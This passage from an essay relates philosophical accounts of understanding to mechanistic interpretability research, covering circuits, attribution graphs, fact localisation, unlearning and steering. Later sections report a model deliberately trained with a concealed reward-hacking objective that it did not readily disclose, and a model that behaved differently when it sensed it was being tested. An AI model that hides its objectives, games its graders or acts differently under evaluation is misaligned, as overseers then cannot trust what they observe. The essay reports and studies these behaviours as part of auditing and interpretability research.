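This problem appears to extend beyond tiny networks. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuit a search finds can change substantially when researchers swap some of the examples for others that represent the same concept. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different parts but the same function in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the rival circuits it examined were not interchangeable, so a researcher may not be able to use whichever circuit she happens to find. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes tests of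 every subset of the groups of neurons behind language models' answers to ordinary questions. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

Suppose a researcher's search returns one explanation, which she accepts, and it happens to be right. Other explanations would have passed the same tests, and with slightly different examples the search would have returned one of those. If the explanations differ only in how they describe the same process, she can both know and understand why the network answers as it does. If the others conflict with the right one, they are wrong, and she doesn't know because she can't rule them out. Most reductionists would conclude that she doesn't understand either.

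Hills could say that the researcher with the unstable search understands, provided she can answer what-if questions about the mechanism. Kvanvig could agree as long as she has never heard of the alternative explanations. If she has read the paper by Méloux and colleagues, her own evidence gives her no reason to prefer the explanation she found. For Pritchard, whether a researcher understands depends on where the luck comes in. A researcher whose tests exclude the alternatives, but who works in a field full of weaker tests, is like someone who asks the one honest fire officer. The researcher with the unstable search is in a different position because her own source is unreliable.

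To judge between these views, suppose that two researchers each toss a coin to choose between two conflicting explanations, and only one of them gets the right explanation. They reason equally well about their chosen mechanisms. The winner's predictions about new inputs will be right, but she has no more reason to rely on them than the loser has to rely on hers. This matters in practice because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out, explanations that fit the observed data equally well can disagree arbitrarily about untested data. If we say that the winner still understands the network because she has the right model and can use it, then a person can understand a network without being entitled to trust her own explanation of it, which is not the kind of understanding a safety team would want.

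### Explanations that are strictly false

Knowledge is factive, meaning a person can know something only if it is true. Understanding seems to be factive too, because someone with false beliefs about how the Titanic sank doesn't understand how it sank. Elgin argues that understanding doesn't always require truth, because scientists often understand things through theories and models they know to be false.

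Her best-known example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, where R is a constant. The model behind it treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and don't attract each other, which isn't true of any real gas. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 0 °C in 22.4 litres, the law gives a pressure of 1 atmosphere, and the more accurate van der Waals equation gives 0.995. In a 1-litre container, the law gives 22.4 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 19.8. The law still helps people understand why compressing or heating a gas raises its pressure.

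Elgin also points out that false theories can improve understanding. A seven-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes is strictly wrong, since both descended from a common ancestor that was not an ape. But she understands more than a child who thinks humans and apes are unrelated. Copernicus wrongly thought that the earth's path around the sun was a circle, but his theory still advanced our understanding of the planets.

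Kvanvig allows understanding to include false beliefs about minor points but not central ones. This distinction is hard to apply to the modular-addition network. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right about the middle step in such networks, people who learned the clock explanation may have a false belief about how the network combines two angles. That belief seems central to explaining how the network adds, but it is minor if someone only wants to know why 59 nearly ties with 17 on one circle. Elgin could compare these people with Copernicus, who was right that the Earth orbits the Sun but wrong about the shape of the orbit.

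Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, applies the argument to methods such as LIME, which explain one decision of a complex model with a much simpler one. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, LIME makes small changes to the application and records how the output changes. It then fits an equation that approximates the model's behaviour for similar applications, and presents the factors with the most weight, perhaps income and debt. The bank's model doesn't use that equation, and the equation sometimes gives different answers. Critics therefore say LIME rationalises decisions instead of explaining them, and gives only "ersatz understanding".

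Fleisher replies that the same complaint would count against the ideal gas law. He describes three benefits that help to distinguish a useful idealisation from a mistake. A useful idealisation makes the model simple enough for people to follow. It marks some factors as unimportant, as the gas law does by setting the attraction between molecules to zero. It can also hide factors that matter, to bring out one pattern among many. For example, a model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, so that chance and genetic mixing don't obscure the long-term benefits of sharing. These benefits are only signs of a good idealisation, because a model must also fit the evidence and predict well. Fleisher admits that current methods often disagree about which factors explain the same decision. He claims that false explanations can give understanding, not that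 they always do.

### Attribution graphs

Mechanistic interpretability has its own explanations of this kind. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. They explained its answers with attribution graphs, diagrams of how features affect one another on the way to an output. They built these graphs in several steps:

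1. They trained a second network to imitate the model's layers of units, using 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than the original units. Putting these features in place of the units gives a "replacement model".
2. For each prompt, they copied the original model's attention patterns into the replacement and kept them fixed. The graph therefore doesn't explain why the model paid attention to some words more than others.
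3. Wherever the replacement's activity differed from the model's, they added an error node to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they give some idea of how much the explanation leaves out.
4. They calculated how much each feature contributed to the others and to the output, and removed those that contributed little.
5. They grouped related features by hand and drew a simplified diagram.

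The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. The original model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained one path from Dallas to Austin through Texas and another that skipped Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real. Some of their other evidence is weaker because their interventions guarantee that certain features will respond as the graph predicts. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

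The model adds two-digit numbers in an unexpected way. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found several paths that work at the same time. One uses the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate the sum. Another uses only their last digits, and works like an entry in a memorised table: if one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the answer ends in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but together they are. If the estimate puts the sum anywhere from 88 to 97, the only candidate that ends in 5 is 95. (A last digit is also a position on a circle with ten places, so this description need not conflict with the circles that researchers have found in other language models.)

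When someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add it to 3 and 5. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but learned separately how to do them.

The method the model describes always gives the right sum, but it isn't a useful idealisation of the mechanism. In the school method, the carried 1 connects the two columns, so an error in the last digits can also make the tens wrong. According to the graph, disabling the model's path for last digits should produce wrong answers of roughly the right size. A person who believes the model's description understands addition, but she will be wrong about what happens when somebody interferes with the model.

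The graphs have some of the benefits that Fleisher describes, since they are much simpler than the model and leave out features that make little difference. But nobody knows what an error node stands for, and it might matter a great deal. With the ideal gas law, by contrast, physicists ignore the attraction between molecules because they know when it is too weak to matter. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small part of what the model does.

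### The reductionist's way out

Hannon defends the view that understanding is factive by separating what a person understands from how she comes to understand it. A false model can lead someone to true beliefs, and it can be more useful than the whole truth to people who couldn't follow the whole truth. A physicist who uses the ideal gas law believes, correctly, that ordinary gases behave approximately as if their molecules took up no space. She doesn't believe that the molecules actually take up no space. A reductionist can therefore say that the physicist's understanding consists in knowing propositions of this kind.

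The analyst already does something similar. Her calculations treat the five circles as equally important, although she knows that some matter more. So her exact figures for 17's lead over 33 without frequency 52 are false, but she knows that the lead shrinks a lot and probably survives.

This reply applies to the best attribution graphs. A researcher who has tested the graph for Dallas knows that the model's answer depends partly on features for Texas, and this is true of the original model as well as the replacement. Similarly, someone who knows that the model combines an estimate of the sum with its last digit knows something true about how the model adds, even if the graph misses other paths. The reply also explains why the model's own description doesn't help, since what it gets right is about arithmetic and not the model. When error nodes account for most of the output, it isn't clear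 that the graph gets anything approximately right, but nobody needs to claim that such a graph gives understanding.

Readers who take a simplified diagram literally are harder for a reductionist to account for. Suppose someone believes that the model contains exactly the groups of features in the Dallas diagram, and nothing else that matters. Her belief is false, and she has never considered whether it is approximately true. The reductionist can point to weaker claims she would accept at once, such as that the Texas features affect the answer. But he can't credit her with knowing every truth one could extract from the diagram, because he has already denied that the archivist knows everything that follows from the list of weights. So he has to say that she understands less than a researcher who knows where the diagram is only approximate. This seems right, because she would be surprised to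 learn that the model can also get from Dallas to Austin without Texas.

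## What mechanistic explanations have enabled researchers to do

Someone who understands a model through a mechanistic explanation should be able to do things she couldn't do before, such as change the model's behaviour, find a hidden fault or predict its answer to a new question. All three positions expect this, but they disagree about whether these abilities constitute the understanding or result from it.

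The more useful cases for comparing the positions are those in which a person knows something about how a model works but can't change it as she wants, or controls it well without knowing how it works. Researchers have looked into both possibilities, but mostly by comparing methods. If a program successfully edits a model using a fact about its mechanism, that shows the fact was useful, but not whether anybody understood the model.

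### Knowing where a model stores a fact

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" must have stored that fact somewhere in its weights. Researchers often look for the place by causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. They run the model on the sentence and save its activations.
2. They run it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle". In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
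3. They copy the saved activations of a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers seem to carry.

An engineer who wants to replace the fact would presumably edit the layers that tracing picks out. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, could state correctly. They tried to make the model give a false answer using ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of a single layer, and they applied it at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or 99 per cent.

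At layer 6, where people normally use ROME on this model, the average score was 99 per cent. Facts that tracing located more strongly at that layer were slightly harder to edit there (correlation −0.13). Across all nine layers, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

In this first test there was little variation for tracing to predict, since ROME scored above 96 per cent at every layer except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. Much more was therefore left to explain than in the first test, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

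They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so editing one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, tracing may correctly identify where the information passes through the model and still be a poor guide to which layer is best to edit.

A researcher who has the tracing results therefore knows something true about the model's internals, but she edits the model no better than a colleague who always picks layer 6. She seems to have knowledge without the matching ability, but "the fact is at layer 17" is hardly a mechanistic explanation, because it leaves out what layer 17 does with the fact. Lawler would say the researcher is missing the link between the layer and the answer, which is something she could know.

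### Later tests of localisation

Tracing might also have pointed to the wrong places. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by deciding in advance where a model would store some information. They studied unlearning, which means removing part of what a model has learned without retraining it from scratch, using two models with 7 to 8 billion weights and a set of questions about fictitious authors.

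The researchers first trained each model on 90 per cent of the questions, letting all its weights change. Then they randomly chose a tenth of the places where its layers of units can store facts, and taught it the remaining questions by changing only those places. Finally, they tried to remove what the model had learned from the second set of questions, by changing either the places that held it or the same number of other places chosen at random.

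Knowing the right places made no clear difference to unlearning. Lee and colleagues compared using the right places with using the wrong ones for four unlearning methods on both models, with two measures of how well a method forgets some answers while keeping others. None of the 16 differences was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3), and sometimes the wrong places gave the better result. In a separate test, three published methods for finding the right places all did worse than a random choice.

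In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used a similar design and reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and let training on each group's details change only the 5 per cent of the available weights assigned to that group. Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from giving out the details but mostly changed other weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted a simple method to the assigned weights, it erased the details thoroughly and withstood the attacks.

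The two results may be compatible. Lee and colleagues measured what a model still revealed after unlearning, while Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the lost information. Perhaps changes in many parts of a model can suppress an answer, but removing the information behind it requires changing the part that stores it. Unlike Lee and colleagues, Boglioni and colleagues also kept the details to be forgotten and those to be retained in separate weights, so a precise change put fewer of the retained details at risk. Both teams planted the information artificially, and Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to models that learned in the ordinary way.

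Unlike those two experiments, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) used an explanation of how a model retrieves a fact. Earlier research had suggested that some layers of units look up an athlete's sport and add it to the model's representation of the athlete, and that later parts of the model extract the sport and turn it into an answer. To find the layers that look up the sport in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Guo and colleagues trained probes to read the sport from the activations after each layer, and picked the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then trained only those layers to make the model give false sports for 16 or 64 athletes, and compared the results with those of training an equal number of weights picked by causal tracing.

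The researchers asked about the athletes in a multiple-choice format, which they had not used in training. Models with look-up edits gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the other edited models. The researchers also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited according to causal tracing recovered as much as 63 per cent of what they had supposedly forgotten, against about 20 per cent for models with look-up edits. A probe could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited by tracing.

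The two-stage explanation accounts for this pattern. If someone edits only the second stage, the true sport is still inside the model, which may use it when asked a different kind of question. Guo and colleagues chose where to edit with this in mind. Their choice did not always have an advantage, though. When they changed the sport of all athletes in one sport to golf, most choices of layers worked about equally well.

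Hase and colleagues tested a fact about location, while Guo and colleagues used an account of what each part does, and only that account gave a clear practical benefit. This fits Lawler's claim that knowing what a result depends on differs from knowing how the two are connected. The result doesn't favour Hills over Sliwa, because the account of the two stages is itself a set of propositions. The experiment also measured the edits rather than the people who made them, so a student who copied the list of layers into a script would have produced the same edited model.

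Two further results show that the usefulness of localisation depends on how finely it is done and what is being located. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that choosing single units instead of whole layers made edits more successful and damaged similar facts less than methods based on causal tracing did, but made the text somewhat less fluent. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) tries to explain why unlearning research often reports large benefits from localisation when its own tests in other settings did not. It proposes that circuits for factual knowledge lie mainly in the layers of units and tend to stay in place during further training, while circuits for some skills depend on attention and move. A researcher's true belief about where a skill is located may therefore become false after a little more training.

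### Controlling a model without knowing its mechanism

People can control a model without knowing anything about its mechanism. For example, a user can tell a chatbot to answer in French. Engineers can also fine-tune a model (train it further on examples of the behaviour they want) without looking at a feature or a circuit.

Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, distinguish between "comprehension", which is knowing that something is so, and "enabledness", which is knowing how to do something. People can gain either from an explanation, and each can be shallow or deep. One of their examples is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles" by counting down from 99 in a loop. A beginner can make the song start at 77 by changing one number. To correct the line that reads "1 bottles", she would have to rearrange the loop, and Buschmeier and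 colleagues think complex actions like this regularly need some comprehension.

Somebody who controls a language model by prompting it, like the beginner who changes 99 to 77, can get the result she wants without knowing why it worked.

*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared this kind of control with methods built on features, testing how well each can make a model bring a given concept into its answers. If the concept is medieval castles and the user asks for a pasta recipe, the model should mention castles, still give the recipe and write fluently. One can ask for castles in the prompt or fine-tune the model on suitable examples. One can also find a castle feature with a sparse autoencoder and add it to the activations while the model writes.

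On two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, prompting worked best, fine-tuning came next, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at detecting whether a text contained a concept. They did worse than a much simpler method that takes the average activity on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the simpler method had labelled examples of each concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds its features without labels.

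Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar disappointment in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A simple probe on the model's raw activations worked very well, even on kinds of requests absent from its training examples. Probes on sparse autoencoder features did worse on those new kinds, where researchers had hoped interpretable features would help most. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

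These comparisons show that success in controlling or monitoring a model is weak evidence that anyone understands it. They test methods rather than people, and they don't show that mechanistic explanations are useless, since a feature is only one ingredient of such an explanation and may poorly describe what the model uses. On all three positions, writing the castle prompt isn't enough to show that a person understands why the model mentioned castles. Hills would ask her to explain the answer and to handle altered versions of the model, and Sharkey and colleagues would ask whether she had used any knowledge of its mechanisms.

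Some cases lie in between. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when there were signs that it was being tested. The researchers identified a direction in the model's activations connected with awareness of being tested, and suppressed it to see how the model behaved otherwise. This useful fact about the internals let them answer one what-if question, but they did not have a full account of how the model recognises a test.

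### Searching a model for a hidden objective

An auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) tested what people could do with information about a model's internals, which the experiments described so far did not. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not readily disclose. During training, an automatic grader often scores a model's answers, and such graders have faults, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from the graders by exploiting faults like these.

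Four teams who knew nothing about this training then looked for worrying behaviour in the model and tried to find its cause. Three of them had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to expose it. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

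The fourth team may not have failed because it lacked access to the model's internals, since it also lacked the training data, which contained strong clues. Four teams is also a very small sample. If exactly one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as inexperience, there was a one in four chance that it would be the one with restricted access. A better comparison would give the training data to every team or to none, and vary only access to the internals. Karvonen and colleagues later found that mechanistic tools gave AI agents no clear advantage in investigations, which is a reason not to assume that such a comparison would favor the teams with access.

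The game also measured discovery more than understanding. A winning team learned that the model puts chocolate in unsuitable recipes because it is trying to please its graders. This knowledge is valuable, and Barez and colleagues see the game as practice for finding a hidden goal that arose by accident in a future model. But a team could win without knowing how the network represents a grader or how that representation changes a recipe. Someone who heard the answer from the winners could also repeat it, as the hearer did with the circles. The organisers could have tested whether the winners understood more than this person by asking both to predict how the model would respond to a fault in the graders that nobody had mentioned.

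### Predicting a model's answers

Other studies have asked people for predictions of this kind, but with simpler explanations than circuits. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) let people study a classifier's decisions with explanations, then asked them to predict its decisions on other inputs without explanations. In a second test, people saw one decision and its explanation, then predicted what the classifier would do with an altered input. Of the five kinds of explanation tested, LIME, which Fleisher defended, helped people predict decisions about tables of data. Explanations that compared the input with a typical example helped with altered inputs. The other kinds brought no clear benefit, and people's ratings of an explanation did not indicate whether it would help them.

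*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which a total of 3,800 people saw a model that estimated apartment prices. The model used either a few or many facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see how it weighted them. When the model used only a few facts, people who could see the weights were better at predicting its estimates. But people who could see a model's weights were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

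Here, seeing how a model works gave people one useful ability but not another. This fits Hills's view that a person can have some of the abilities without the rest. But Grimm could reasonably reply that noticing when an estimate is much too high requires knowledge of apartments, which a good mental model of the pricing formula doesn't provide.

Both studies are several years old, and neither used a mechanistic explanation of a language model. They show that an experimenter can measure how an explanation affects people's predictions, but they don't show how much a reader gains from an account of circles or an attribution graph.

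### Overrating one's own understanding

Asking people whether they understand something is an unreliable substitute for such tests. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then had to write out, step by step, how some of the devices work, and they rated their understanding lower afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

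The fall was much larger for knowledge of devices than for other kinds of knowledge. Participants judged fairly accurately how well they knew the capitals of countries, everyday procedures and the plots of films they had seen. So people seem to have particular trouble judging how well they understand mechanisms.

This gives a non-reductionist only weak evidence that understanding a mechanism differs in kind from knowing facts, because there is another explanation. A person who tries to recall the capital of Hungary can tell at once whether she has an answer, but it isn't clear what would count as a complete explanation of how a lock works. Keil, quoted by Buschmeier and colleagues, later remarked that explanations have "relatively unclear end states". Even if understanding a lock consisted in knowing thirty propositions, someone who knew five of them could easily fail to notice that the others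 were missing.

The illusion also affects people who use explanations of AI systems. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave people without technical training explanations of how much each factor had raised or lowered a model's output in single cases. The participants had to work out from these how the model behaved in general. In both a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107, participants became less confident that they understood the model once the researchers tested their understanding.

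Researchers who study circuits are experts, but this may not protect them from overestimating how well they understand a network. Two teams have held conflicting views about the same modular-addition network, and both presumably felt that they understood it. An explanation in terms of circles and angles is also unusually satisfying. A reader could test her own understanding as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did, by writing down how the network gets from two separate angles to the combined one and noticing where she gets stuck.

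### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much the missing steps matter. In late 2025, Neel Nanda, who had led the work on the modular-addition network, and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for what they call pragmatic interpretability, while Leo Gao of OpenAI defended a more ambitious goal. Barez and colleagues describe both programmes.

Pragmatic researchers choose tasks, such as finding a hidden objective, that they can test on today's models and that resemble problems they expect with more powerful ones. They judge a method by whether it helps with the task, and they are willing to use prompting or read a model's written reasoning if that works better than studying its internals. They don't think people need a complete account of a model to make it safer.

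Ambitious researchers want to reverse-engineer a model until they have a transparent theory that predicts what its algorithms will do. They argue that a partial account can't guarantee safety, because a deceptive process could be hidden in the unexplained part. Gao accepts that current methods fall far short of such a theory and proposes measuring progress by standards that become stricter over time. One standard is whether people can predict a feature's activity from its description. Another is whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it explains.

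The 2025 comparisons favour the pragmatic side on one point. If prompting controls a model better than features do, an engineer who only needs control has no reason to use features. Practical tests also guard against explanations that merely feel satisfying. But a test can miss differences it doesn't measure. Many of the edits that Guo and colleagues studied looked successful when judged by whether the model still gave the old answer to the original question. Differences between the edits appeared only when the researchers changed the format of the question or retrained the model. Their account of the two stages gave them reasons to try both.

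The ambitious argument is strongest when someone needs to know that something is absent. The winners of the auditing game could stop when they found the hidden objective. If a team finds nothing, it can't tell whether the model has no such objective or has one that its methods missed. A complete account would show which is true, but nobody has one for a large model, and even the short proofs described earlier become uninformative when the unexplained parts are too large. For now, the choice is mostly between incomplete accounts. Barez and colleagues describe a compromise in which researchers train models to have simpler internals from the start, but Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether this can lead to complete accounts.

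A researcher's side in this dispute doesn't determine their side in the philosophical one, although pragmatic researchers may sound like Hills and ambitious ones like Grimm. A pragmatic researcher can believe that understanding requires a mental model and still think that safety work seldom needs much understanding, and an ambitious researcher can be a reductionist who wants to know all the relevant propositions.

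### An experiment that could separate the positions

None of these studies made sure that people knew the same facts before comparing what they could do, so reductionists can attribute every difference in performance to a difference in knowledge. But Hase and colleagues' findings count against the cruder view that any true fact about a network's internals improves control, and the success of prompting counts against the similarly crude view that control is enough for understanding.

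A teacher could run a better experiment with the modular-addition network. She would teach two groups of students the score formula, the five frequencies and the rule for removing one of them, until everyone could state all of it. One group would then practise predicting what happens when a frequency is removed, while the other spent the same time reciting the material. Finally, both groups would predict the effects of new removals and attempt a task neither had practised, diagnosing damaged copies of the network from the errors those copies make. If the first group did better, the teacher would ask its members to tell the others everything they had noticed, and test everyone again on new examples.

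| Position | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Reductionism | The first group has learned further propositions during its practice. Once its members have shared them, the two groups do equally well. |
| Understanding as an ability | The first group stays ahead at predicting removals after sharing what it noticed. It need not be any better at diagnosis. |
| Understanding as a mental model | The first group stays ahead, and it is also better at diagnosis, because both tasks draw on the same model. |

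The last two rows would be hard to tell apart if practice helped with both tasks, since Hills could say that the two abilities overlap. The first row differs more clearly from the others. A reductionist could explain a lasting gap by saying that practice gives people propositions they can't put into words, as Stanley and Williamson might. But this version of reductionism would predict the same results as Hills's view, so no experiment of this kind could decide between them.
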